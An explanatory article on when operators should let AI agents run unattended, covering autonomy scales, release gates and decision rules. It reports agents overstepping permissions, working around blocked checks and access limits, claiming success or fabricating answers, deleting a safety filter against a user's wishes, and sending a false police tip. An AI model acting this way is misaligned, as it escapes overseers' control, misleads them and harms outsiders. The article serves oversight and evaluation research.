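# Activation criteria for unattended autonomous AI systems

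## What does it mean to activate an AI system unattended?

An AI system runs unattended when nobody watches or approves its actions as it takes them, even if someone reads the record later. Activation is the decision to let it run that way. Each decision covers one configuration, which is a specific model with specific tools and permissions doing a specific kind of work. The operator is the organisation that switches the system on and is responsible for what it does. Activation criteria are the conditions that must hold before the operator activates the system.

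Engineers have graded how much a machine may do alone since at least 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the car industry's levels of driving automation back to that scale. The question now also applies to language-model agents in ordinary offices. The AI developer Anthropic found that by spring 2026, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, has research agents that work overnight and hand finished code changes to people for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

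### Agents, and how closely people watch them

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop. It receives a goal, plans a step, takes the step with a tool (for example, by running a command or filling in a web form), reads the result and plans again, until it judges the job finished or something stops it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) requires only that an agent have tools it can use to act, while stricter definitions also require perception, reasoning and planning.

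Whether an agent can be left unattended depends heavily on its harness, the software around the model. The harness holds the agent's memory, its written procedures, its connections to tools and the limits on what it may touch. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to add a feature to a large codebase, run the tests and submit the change. The same model does this more reliably when it has stored project knowledge and a harness that orders the steps and checks the outputs. The paper traces many of the largest gains in reliability to changes of this kind, made without changing the model. So an operator cannot tell from a model's test scores whether a particular agent is fit to run unattended, and a correct assessment can become wrong when the agent is given a new tool.

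Under the closest supervision, the agent proposes each action and waits for a person to approve it. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Under looser supervision, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. Users move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users turned off manual approval entirely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention. That is plausible, but people also have more to interrupt when nobody checks the agent's actions beforehand.

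Supervision is looser still when people review the system's actions afterwards, as at Nuro, and looser again when nobody reads an agent's log unless somebody complains. Both count as unattended, because a person who reads the record later cannot prevent what the system has already done. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between real-time oversight, in which a person can halt or override a single output before it does harm, and slower kinds that use days or weeks of data to prevent future harm.

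Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, offer a finer scale based on the user's role. At the first level, the user plans and the agent helps on request. At the second, the agent shares the work with the user, and at the third it leads the work and consults the user along the way. A fourth-level agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. A fifth-level agent leaves the user only an activity log and an emergency off-switch. The design level does not determine whether a system is unattended, because even a fifth-level agent is attended if someone is reading its log. A fourth-level agent must recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues list as an open problem, and if it misses one, the action goes ahead with nobody watching.

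### Building, releasing, activating

People often conflate three decisions that different people can make at different times: a developer's decision to build a capability, its decision to release a model to customers, and an operator's decision to let one configuration run unattended. The operator may be the developer or a customer.

A model can be in use well before its general release. In April 2026, Anthropic was already using Claude Mythos Preview heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and other agent work, while offering it outside only to certain customers as a limited preview. A model can also be on general sale while most of its users still approve every command. Anthropic did not need a new model to change Claude Code's default in August 2026. It replaced the user's approval with an automated check that reads each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive,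 irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The change removed the step that had kept a person at the keyboard, but it did not by itself make any session unattended, because a user can still watch.

What a system can do and what people let it do change separately, and Anthropic's usage data give some sign of this. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump with each new model, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably explain part of the increase. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. These figures are almost a year old and cover a single product.

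*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, distinguishes capability, which belongs to the system, from permission, which depends on where the system is and who is around it. A robot that runs a warehouse on its own has the same abilities in a care home, but not the same permission.

### A capability scale and a permission scale

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026), written by engineers at ExxonMobil, gives the most developed version of this separation. It sets out one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what the organisation lets it do (A1 to A5).

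| Level | Capability (C) | Permission (A) | The human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or reasons simply, and returns a result on request | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it | "Hands on" |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Recommends; people do everything else | "Instructions on" |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Acts, under supervision; each action needs approval, a way back or some other protection | "Eyes on" |
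| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody approves the steps | "Mind on" |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation for long periods, monitoring and adapting | Makes and carries out decisions within policies that people wrote beforehand | "Mind off" |

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits the level it can receive. A C4 system, for example, can receive A4 at most. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the possible damage, whether people can reverse it, who is accountable and what protections exist. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign. Systems start to run unattended at A4, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay at A3 or below.

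Zheng and colleagues' main case is an agent that looks after a data platform fed by drilling sensors. A user asks it to find and fix gaps in the data. A supervising agent passes the request to specialised sub-agents, which find the gap, read the logs for its cause and start a repair job. Each sub-agent alone rates C3. Together they turn a broad goal into a chain of steps and carry them out, so Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4. They advise rating the assembled system in every such case.

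ExxonMobil nevertheless runs it at A3. A person monitors the outcomes, approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. The company withholds A4 because the repair job, a backfill that loads missing past data, can corrupt downstream systems, degrade data quality without any visible error, or waste a lot of computing power if no one oversees it. It was also unwilling to delegate as much as A4 on a platform its production depends on, whatever the agent could do. It allows A3 because people can check the agent's output against a known truth, each sub-agent reasons in short chains of three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. Technical controls also help: limits on repeated loops, an unalterable log, and access rights that follow the user who made the request.

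Two of these reasons conflict. Repairs are reversible, but a bad one may silently degrade the data, and nobody can reverse an error they have not noticed. Reversibility is therefore most useful while a person is watching, and a move to A4 would end that oversight.

A second ExxonMobil system, which helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas wells, is rated C3 but runs at A2, where it only advises. There is no independent ground truth for checking its conclusions, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be retrieved once it is down the well. Both cases come from the company's own account of its systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation across more applications to later work. The cases illustrate well how an operator can reason about permission, but they are weak evidence that the operator chose the right level.

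Level numbers also mean different things in different schemes. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a human must approve each consequential action at A2, while an A3 system acts by itself within bounded authority. A system "approved for A3" therefore has a supervisor at ExxonMobil but may have none elsewhere.

### Operational failure and safety risk

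An operational failure is a failure to do the job. The agent may stop, loop, overspend, get the answer wrong or report work it has not done. Feng and colleagues give two everyday examples, a research assistant that keeps searching for papers without making progress and one that cites references that do not exist.

Safety risk is the chance of harm beyond the failed task, such as injury, lost data, leaked secrets or the use of access that nobody granted. Anthropic describes two examples from its own offices, both caught in time by its automated check. In one, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. In the other, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. Such accidents are only one source of the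 risk. The software developer Simon Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read.

One event can involve both an operational failure and a hazard. Another Claude agent at Anthropic tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and the upload failed. The agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have leaked it. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. An operator who treated the failed upload as only a reliability problem would have missed that the danger came from the agent's attempt to complete the task.

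An agent can also cause harm while doing roughly what its task calls for. On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

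### What the supervisor was supplying

A person attending an AI system performs several functions, and the criteria for activating it unattended must require a substitute for each. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, covers some of these functions for high-risk systems, whose overseers must be able to detect anomalies, override or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) adds that the overseer must know that a risk is imminent, have the power to avert it, be capable of using that power, and want to use it.

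People are poor at noticing dangerous requests when the work is repetitive. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was plainly dangerous. They caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so a careful engineer on a live system might do much better. Willison accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but he points to the 11% of commands that the check let through. If nobody is there, those commands run. In Philadelphia, the police heard about the false tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received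 "false homicide tip"* (2026).

**Stopping.** Software can do some of the stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check for its test environments that blocks an attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a human. But many stops in attended work come from the agent, which halts because it expects an answer. Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). Another 12% were to get a password or other access, and 11% were to get approval. An unattended agent in that position can wait, guess or look for a workaround, and the public code-sharing site was one such workaround. Claude Code's automated check also hands decisions back to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and if nobody is there the work stalls.

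**Repairing.** When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. An unattended agent needs that context beforehand, and its operator needs a way to undo mistakes later. Some actions are much harder to undo than others. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent, whose changes a team can roll back, with one that sends commands to a chemical process. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its customers' agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a client, which is about 8,000 of the just under one million actions in its sample.

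**Taking responsibility.** Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent, and someone clicking through hundreds of requests a day is already close to that position. Running the system unattended shifts responsibility away from that person. At A4, in Zheng and colleagues' account, failures come mostly from the design and the instructions, so the people who set the goals and limits have to answer for them. At A5, the organisation answers for having delegated the decision at all. An automated check cannot take on either responsibility, so the operator must decide before activation who will.

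## Must operational failures and safety risks both be cleared first?

In most cases, both must be cleared first, although clearing them can't guarantee that nothing will go wrong. A high completion rate does not make up for a real chance of severe or irreversible harm, so an operator needs separate limits for operational failures and safety risks. If the possible damage is small and easy to repair, the operator can reasonably accept some of it to get more work done.

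### What "cleared" can mean

An operator who reports a problem as cleared may mean only that they know of no open problem, and how reliable that report is depends on how thoroughly anyone searched. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious.

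Many projects test far less. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests covered anything beyond the agent's basic function, such as security, performance or resilience. A project like that may have no known safety problems because its developers have barely tested for them.

"Cleared" can also mean that the operator acknowledges a failure can happen, but has measured how often it does and shown that the rate is below a limit. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

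Finally, the operator may have contained the problem, which limits the harm however often the failure occurs. An agent that works on a disposable copy of a database can delete that copy every night without harming the original. But the operator has to test the containment too. In all four incidents at Anthropic, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

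The same agent can be cleared in one of these senses but not another, so a sign-off needs to state what the operator has shown. The absence of known problems is not enough for an unattended system, because nobody will be there when an unknown one appears.

### Two agents and two gates

A release gate is a decision point that a system may pass only if it meets stated criteria. A conjunctive gate requires the system to meet every criterion. A compensatory gate combines the criteria into one score or judgement, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another.

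Suppose an operator has two agents that could maintain its databases, a job that takes 400 runs a night. Agent A finishes more of its work than Agent B, but it occasionally destroys data.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs completed | 99.5% | 97% |
| Runs that destroy data | 0.2% | None |
| Unfinished runs a night, on average | 2 | 12 |
| Destructive runs a night, on average | 0.8 | 0 |

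The operator first tries a compensatory gate, with 70% of the weight on completion and 30% on avoiding harm:

- Agent A: 0.7 × 0.995 + 0.3 × 0.998 = 0.996
- Agent B: 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.979

With a threshold of 0.98, the gate admits A and rejects B. The operator then loses data 0.8 times a night, or nearly 300 times a year. A gate that requires both at least 95% completion and harm in at most 1 run in 10,000 admits only B.

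Giving safety 30% of the score counts a destructive run as less than half as bad as an unfinished one (0.3 against 0.7). Choosing A over B prevents ten unfinished runs a night but adds 0.8 destructive ones, so A is the better choice only if a destructive run is less than 12.5 times as bad as an unfinished one. If the operator thinks it is worse than that, the score ranks the agents correctly only when safety carries about 93% of the weight or more. A weighted score can therefore give the right answer, but the operator has to know beforehand how many unfinished runs are as bad as one destructive run, and few people would work that out from a pair of weights.

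Even with the conjunctive gate, a limit of 1 destructive run in 10,000 allows one every 25 nights on average at 400 runs a night. An operator who must not lose the data even once needs backups as well as a limit. The example also assumes the true rates are known, but in practice the operator has only estimates.

### Why success does not repay harm

Averages are a poor guide to agent failures because the failures differ so much in severity. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their severity as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models, combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but treat safety as a separate hard constraint. If safety were part of the score, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still score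 well.

A separate safety score can hide the same problem, though. The score Rabanser and colleagues use is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor one in 4% of tasks. To keep out the more dangerous agent, an operator needs a separate limit on severe violations.

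Completion rates can also include work that the operator would not accept. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under written policies. The benchmark counts a task as a success if it ends in the right state. The paper added six requirements, all of which the agent had to meet: follow the policies, describe them correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Depending on the model, between 27% and 78% of the original successes failed at least one of these requirements.

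The gate also changed which model ranked higher. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 scored 0.68 and Kimi-K2-Thinking 0.61 when only completion counted. With the gate, their scores fell to 0.16 and 0.27. An operator choosing on completion alone would have picked the agent that more often broke the rules or made up details such as prices.

These figures probably overstate the danger. GPT-5, one of the three models tested, judged all six requirements, although a manual check of 131 flagged airline cases confirmed about 94–95% of them. The gate also counts an unanswered question as seriously as a forbidden transaction. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. Rabanser and colleagues found far fewer violations among the most recent models on a corrected set of τ-bench tasks. The change in ranking is the more lasting result, because it shows that the agent that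 completes the most tasks may not be the most compliant.

### How operational faults lead to unsafe acts

There is good evidence against an operator keeping separate lists of operational failures and safety risks and giving each to a different team. An agent whose task fails for an ordinary reason may try to finish it by unsafe means, as with the failed upload at Anthropic.

The clearest evidence from real work comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. They were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for a task or when an outage or bug blocked the work. In one case, an outage in a safety classifier, an automated check on the model's actions, blocked the work, and the model tried unsuccessfully to get past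 the block. The attempts were never subtle and often failed, and the final version of the model made fewer of them than earlier versions.

A rate below 0.01% per completion can still matter, because a completion is a single model output and a long run contains many. If the attempts were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01% would put one in about 1% of 100-completion runs. In practice they cluster around faults, so an agent that behaves well while all its tools work may behave worse during an outage, which can affect hundreds of runs at once.

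Monitoring can only show that the faults and the attempts occur together. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested the connection directly. The researchers built 544 simulated scenarios, each with three tools with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Any of the six could do the job. When an agent tried a narrow tool, the researchers injected a temporary fault unrelated to permissions, such as a connection error. They recorded whether the agent moved to a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones.

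GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. Over 90% of its unnecessary uses of broad permissions therefore came after a harmless fault. It did this in under 10% of scenarios overall, while six of the eleven models tested exceeded 30%. Instructions in the prompt helped only a little once faults occurred, but further training reduced the problem substantially.

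The agent had permission to use the broad tools in this experiment, so Yang and colleagues measured poor judgement about permissions rather than unauthorised access. This makes the result more useful to operators, who can remove any broad tool the job does not need so that no fault can lead the agent to use it.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) reviewed 16,586 user-filed issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. They rated 326 of them high or critical. More than 65% of the failures arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, where something is already broken or not yet working. Agents that could not finish a task often changed their environment, suppressed errors or claimed success when they should have stopped. One agent, trying to fix an error reaching a service, read a local file and exposed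 production secrets in an outside service's logs.

People file issues when something has gone badly, so an operator can't use these numbers to estimate how often an agent will fail. They do show that routine faults can lead to serious harm outside the laboratory.

Newer incidents follow the same pattern. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026). So it relied on containment rather than waiting for evidence that the behaviour had become rarer.

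An operator cannot judge operational failure from a completion rate alone. Two agents may each leave 3% of their runs unfinished, but if one stops and reports the problem while the other tries to get around it, only the first has a purely operational weakness. The operator can find out which kind of agent it has by cutting off a tool during testing and watching what the agent does.

### The case against a strict gate

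Any system that does useful work carries some risk, so no such system could meet a criterion of zero risk. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Acceptable Misalignment* about robots that keep learning after release. People disagree about which values such a robot should follow, those values change, and nobody knows how to encode them in full, so some incidents will happen however good the design. This is a decisive objection to requiring zero risk, but not to setting separate limits for operational failures and safety risks, because a limit already allows for some failures.

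Delay also has drawbacks, because jobs go undone and any people the system would protect stay exposed. Anthropic made a compensatory judgement of this kind about Mythos Preview, deciding that its benefits, above all in defensive cybersecurity, justified risks that seemed manageable. But Anthropic had already narrowed those risks by restricting the model to a small group of partners and urging them not to use it where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse. It was also judging its own product, and a party with less at stake might have judged differently.

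A narrower scope can make a weak system acceptable. Suppose the operator in the example gives agent A only a copy of each database, and replaces the original only after an automatic check finds no data missing. If the check works, A's destructive runs now only waste some computing time and require the job to be repeated. A becomes the better agent because it leaves 2 runs a night unfinished, compared with 12 for the other agent. The operator has changed the configuration to prevent data loss, rather than accepting the loss in exchange for a high completion rate, so the new configuration can pass a conjunctive gate by itself.

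The strongest objection to strict gates is that safeguards can cause operational failures. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, examines agents whose rules conflict, so that no honest answer satisfies all of them. For example, a company may forbid an agent to leave its assigned character, reveal certain data or redirect the customer elsewhere. Each rule may be a sensible precaution, but if the system behind the agent fails, together they may leave it with no honest answer it is allowed to give. The researchers found that agents in this position fabricate answers, including error codes, and keep doing so once they have started.

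Safeguards can also block legitimate work. Al Hasan and Biswas found 12 such refusals among their 547 incidents. In one, a filter for offensive usernames triggered an agent's own safety rules, and the agent deleted the filter against the user's wishes. OpenAI has also had to tune over-cautious safeguards. An operator who keeps adding restrictions until the safety figures look good may give the agent more obstacles, and Mythos Preview's workarounds were most common when it met obstacles.

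This is a strong reason not to judge safety by the number of safeguards, but it does little to justify letting task completion offset harm. If safeguards can damage the work and failed work can lead to harm, the operator has to measure task failures and harm in the same configuration, with the safeguards switched on.

Anthropic ran one test of Mythos Preview that measures both kinds of failure. The model takes over a task partway through, under time pressure and with no person to ask, and the task is hard to finish without side effects. It fails if it does something destructive or if it gives up without checking for a safe way to proceed. A safety limit alone would pass an agent that refuses every task, because such an agent never destroys anything. The final model was destructive in 0.3% of cases and ineffective in another 0.5%. The scenarios were simulated and designed to tempt the model,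 so neither figure predicts what would happen in ordinary work.

### When residual risk is acceptable

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the operator has applied its safeguards. Van Lier and colleagues argue that this risk does not become acceptable merely because the operator has taken every available measure. They argue that it must be limited and justified, and that its assessment must stay open to revision.

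A risk is limited if there is a credible bound on the harm. Probability and severity both matter, as do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether small harms could add up to a large one. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects stay contained and are easy to repair, but a low probability does not excuse a catastrophic or irreversible harm. Agent A fails this condition when it has direct access to the databases, but could meet it with copies and a reliable check.

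Whether a risk is justified depends on who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and whether those affected can get protection or redress. An operator that risks its own data can decide for itself how much a finished job is worth. If the data belongs to customers, they bear the loss while the operator gains from the finished jobs, and a score that subtracts the customers' losses from the operator's gains hides this difference. The Philadelphia police, who received Claude's false tip, had no part in deciding that the exercise was worth the risk. Harm to outsiders therefore needs a limit that cannot be relaxed because the operator benefits.

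The third condition is that the assessment can change. Van Lier and colleagues use the example of playground equipment that was safe when installed but now burns children in hotter summers. An agent's surroundings can change much faster than a playground's, through a new tool, a new kind of input or a change in how other software uses the agent's output.

The account requires reducing risk "as far as reasonably possible" but gives no numbers, which is where an operator would most like help. Two careful reviewers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same agent. Van Lier and colleagues wrote the account for robots and leave systems built on language models to later work. Its questions about reversibility and who bears the harm still apply just as well to a deleted database as to a robot in someone's home.

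### Firm limits, with trade-offs below them

The most promising rule combines both kinds of gate. The operator sets limits for severe harm and does not relax them for any benefit, but weighs lesser failures against speed, cost and completed work. This follows the suggestion by Cao and colleagues to grade violations by risk, but excludes the gravest violations from the weighing.

In the example, agent A with direct access fails the firm limit, so its completion rate doesn't affect the decision. If the operator could fully restore anything A destroys, destruction would move into the lower tier, and the operator could compare 0.8 restorations a night with ten extra unfinished runs. A would then be the sensible choice if one restoration is less bad than 12.5 unfinished runs. The operator can discuss that threshold directly, whereas before it was implicit in the weights.

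The rule can fail if operators misclassify a failure. For example, ExxonMobil's data repairs are reversible only if somebody notices the damage. Operators also have a motive to call a harm minor if a stricter label would keep the system switched off. They should assign failures to tiers before seeing the test results, and treat damage as reversible only if they have detected and reversed it in a trial.

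Small failures can also add up. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small set of development data. The agent chose an expensive database without warning, and the developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. No single day's charge would have looked severe. The lower tier therefore needs a cap on total damage, such as a spending limit, as well as a judgement about each failure.

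How much room is left for trade-offs depends on what the system can do and to whom.

**Agents in a sealed workspace.** The case for trade-offs is strongest when a coding agent works overnight on an isolated copy and hands its changes to a person in the morning. If the agent finishes only 70% of its tasks, the operator loses some computing time and can decide whether the completed work is worth it. The firm limits are that the workspace must not give the agent a route to live systems and that a person must review the code before anyone uses it.

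**Agents that act on live systems or outsiders.** An office agent that sends messages, changes records or pays refunds needs both tiers. The operator can accept clumsier replies in exchange for speed, but should set firm limits on leaked data, permanent deletion and large payments. The agent also needs higher operational reliability than an assistant does. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably the rest may be useful to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable if its output is the final action.

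The argument for clearing both operational failures and safety risks before activation holds almost fully for machines that can injure people, such as driverless cars or agents that control chemical processes. The two kinds of failure are also hard to separate, since a car that stops in the wrong place has both failed to do its job and created a hazard. Deciding whether such a machine is ready still involves some weighing. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, makes an overall judgement about readiness, which is defensible as long as good results in one area cannot excuse a serious danger in another.

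The argument from delay is strongest when the system prevents the same kind of severe harm that it might cause. An automated defence against cyberattacks could occasionally shut down a healthy service and still leave its users much safer than they would be without it. A fixed risk limit that ignores the attacks the system stops could then do more harm than good. The operator should set the limit by comparing the risk of running the system with the risk of leaving it off, and check that the people exposed to its mistakes are the ones it protects.

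## How is a release gate built?

A release gate has seven parts: a description of the exact configuration under review, criteria with limits, evidence for each criterion, a rule that turns the evidence into a decision, people with the authority to decide, conditions on the approval, and a record. The operator should settle the criteria, limits and rule before testing starts, because someone who has already seen the results can choose limits that the agent meets.

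### Readiness reviews in spaceflight and software

Engineers built gates like this long before AI agents existed. *NPR 7123.1D*, NASA's rules for engineering projects, requires a series of reviews as a project moves from design to production. Each review has entrance criteria and success criteria. The entrance criteria are the tasks and documents that the project must finish before the review can begin, as NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* explains for software. The success criteria are what the reviewers must find to be true. For the design reviews, the technical team, the project manager and the review's chair agree on the success criteria beforehand.

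Before the review of the detailed design, for example, the project must list all single points of failure and explain why it accepts each one. The reviewers must then find that the remaining safety and reliability risks will be acceptable. Listing the evidence a project must bring separately from the findings reviewers must make lets the chair send a team away when evidence is missing, instead of asking the reviewers to guess.

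Google uses a similar review for software. Its site reliability engineers, who keep services running, carry out a production readiness review before they take over a service. According to Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model*, they check, for example, whether an update would affect too much of the system at once and whether failures that users can see set off an alert. They take responsibility only after the service has improved enough, so the people who will deal with its failures help decide whether it is ready. Each service typically took two or three engineers six to nine months.

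Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, chose a lighter process. In AWS's *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022), teams assess their own services against questions drawn from past incidents. Before launch, they must fix any unmitigated risks they find, according to AWS's *OPS07-BP02 Ensure a consistent review of operational readiness*. Self-assessment is quick, but it depends on the candour of a team that wants to launch. Google's process is better for an unattended agent that can harm outsiders.

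Conventional software mostly does the same thing given the same input, but an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The yes-or-no checklists in these reviews can't account for that variation, so an agent's gate also needs statistics.

### The configuration under review

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines an agent as the combination of its prompt, its tools, its model and the logic that orders its steps. The model includes its version and the settings that control how random its output is. A change to any of the four produces a different agent. In Bhardwaj's example, a customer-support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right place on Monday. The model's provider then updates the model without notice. By Wednesday the figure is 71%, which the company learns from customer complaints.

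An operator should fix the model version if the provider allows it, and otherwise repeat a short test regularly. The software that launches the agent can also compare the current configuration with the approved one and block the launch if they differ.

An unattended system needs a fuller description than Bhardwaj's, which leaves out permissions and the environment. The incidents in Anthropic's misconfigured simulation showed that the operator should test the environment rather than trust its description.

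The description should also state how often the agent will run, because harm that is rare per run becomes frequent at high volume. An approval for 100 runs a night does not cover 10,000 a night, even for the same agent.

### Criteria and the evidence for them

A report from an international meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, sets out a principle called "validated deployment". Under this principle, the release criteria should depend on the agent's autonomy, its capabilities and the sensitivity of its field. Developers should build the test environments and grading methods. Deployers, the organisations that put the agent to use, should set the criteria and choose the level of autonomy. Independent outside evaluators should then check under realistic conditions that the agent meets the criteria. The same criteria should govern updates and withdrawal.

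The principle contains no thresholds or decision rule, so it gives an operator little help in choosing a limit. The report is good evidence that experts want deployment to be a formal decision, because more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of AI developers and government institutes.

Huo and colleagues recommend that the agent's team and experts in the field first read a sample of trajectories, the full sequences of actions the agent took, to find out how it tends to fail. The criteria should then cover correctness, safety and compliance, and should refer to trajectories or to results over many runs. For example, if an agent approves a loan correctly without checking the applicant's income, it would pass a test of the final answer but fail a criterion that requires the check. In a test environment that copies the live one, the operator should also look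 at which files the agent wrote, which records it changed and which services it called.

Different criteria need different kinds of evidence. The operator has to run an agent many times to learn how often it misreads a request. A direct attempt to get into the payroll system is more informative about whether the agent can reach it than a thousand runs in which the agent never tried. The operator has to hold a drill at night to learn whether staff can stop the agent then.

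The tests also lose value if developers can tune the agent to them. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes keeping a final set of tests hidden from the agent under review, alongside a changing set built from real failures. Developers must also decide when an agent has been tested enough. Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted measure for this, and practitioners rely on their own judgement.

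### A decision rule with three outcomes

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, has the most explicit decision rule. It uses two inputs: V, the verdict of the tests, and C, a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the agent's possible behaviour the tests covered. The operator chooses a minimum coverage, C_min. The gate then gives one of three results:

- **Deploy** if V = pass and C ≥ C_min.
- **Block** if V = fail.
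- **Refer to a person** if V = inconclusive, or if C < C_min and the tests have not failed.

The framework tests each scenario by running the agent repeatedly and calculating a confidence interval, the range of true success rates that fits the results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

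Suppose the operator requires 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs the interval is about 79% to 96%, so the test is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs. After 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes, although its observed success rate is still 90%.

The gate passes a set of scenarios only if every scenario passes. The operator fixes in advance the required success rate, the tolerated error rates, the minimum coverage and the maximum number of runs.

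Bhardwaj sends inconclusive results to a person because a team may prefer to go ahead under human oversight rather than block every release that lacks decisive evidence. There is a good case for this, since automatically blocking or deploying the agent would treat a shortage of evidence as proof that it is bad or good. A person can order more runs, narrow the agent's task or keep it under supervision.

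But the person knows no more about the agent's success rate than the test showed. Yang's rule is stricter, and the agent does not get permission if the evaluator is uncertain. The two approaches are compatible if the agent stays off, or supervised, until the person has decided. AgentAssay's software lets a team treat an inconclusive result as only a warning, and an operator activating an unattended agent should not use that setting.

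Another weakness of the rule is that high scores on some measures of coverage can make up for a low score on another. The coverage figure is the geometric mean of five measures, one of which is the share of the agent's tools that the tests used. If the tests used only three of ten tools but scored perfectly on the other four measures, coverage would be 0.79. An operator with a minimum of 0.75 would then deploy the agent without testing seven of its tools, one of which might send payments. The operator should require separate tests of every tool that can do serious damage.

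Bhardwaj's procedure for running the gate compares a new version of an agent with the previous one, so a pass means only that the agent has not become noticeably worse. An unsafe agent can therefore pass if the previous version was also unsafe. A first activation needs a fixed required rate, as in the 85% example.

### Who decides, and on what terms

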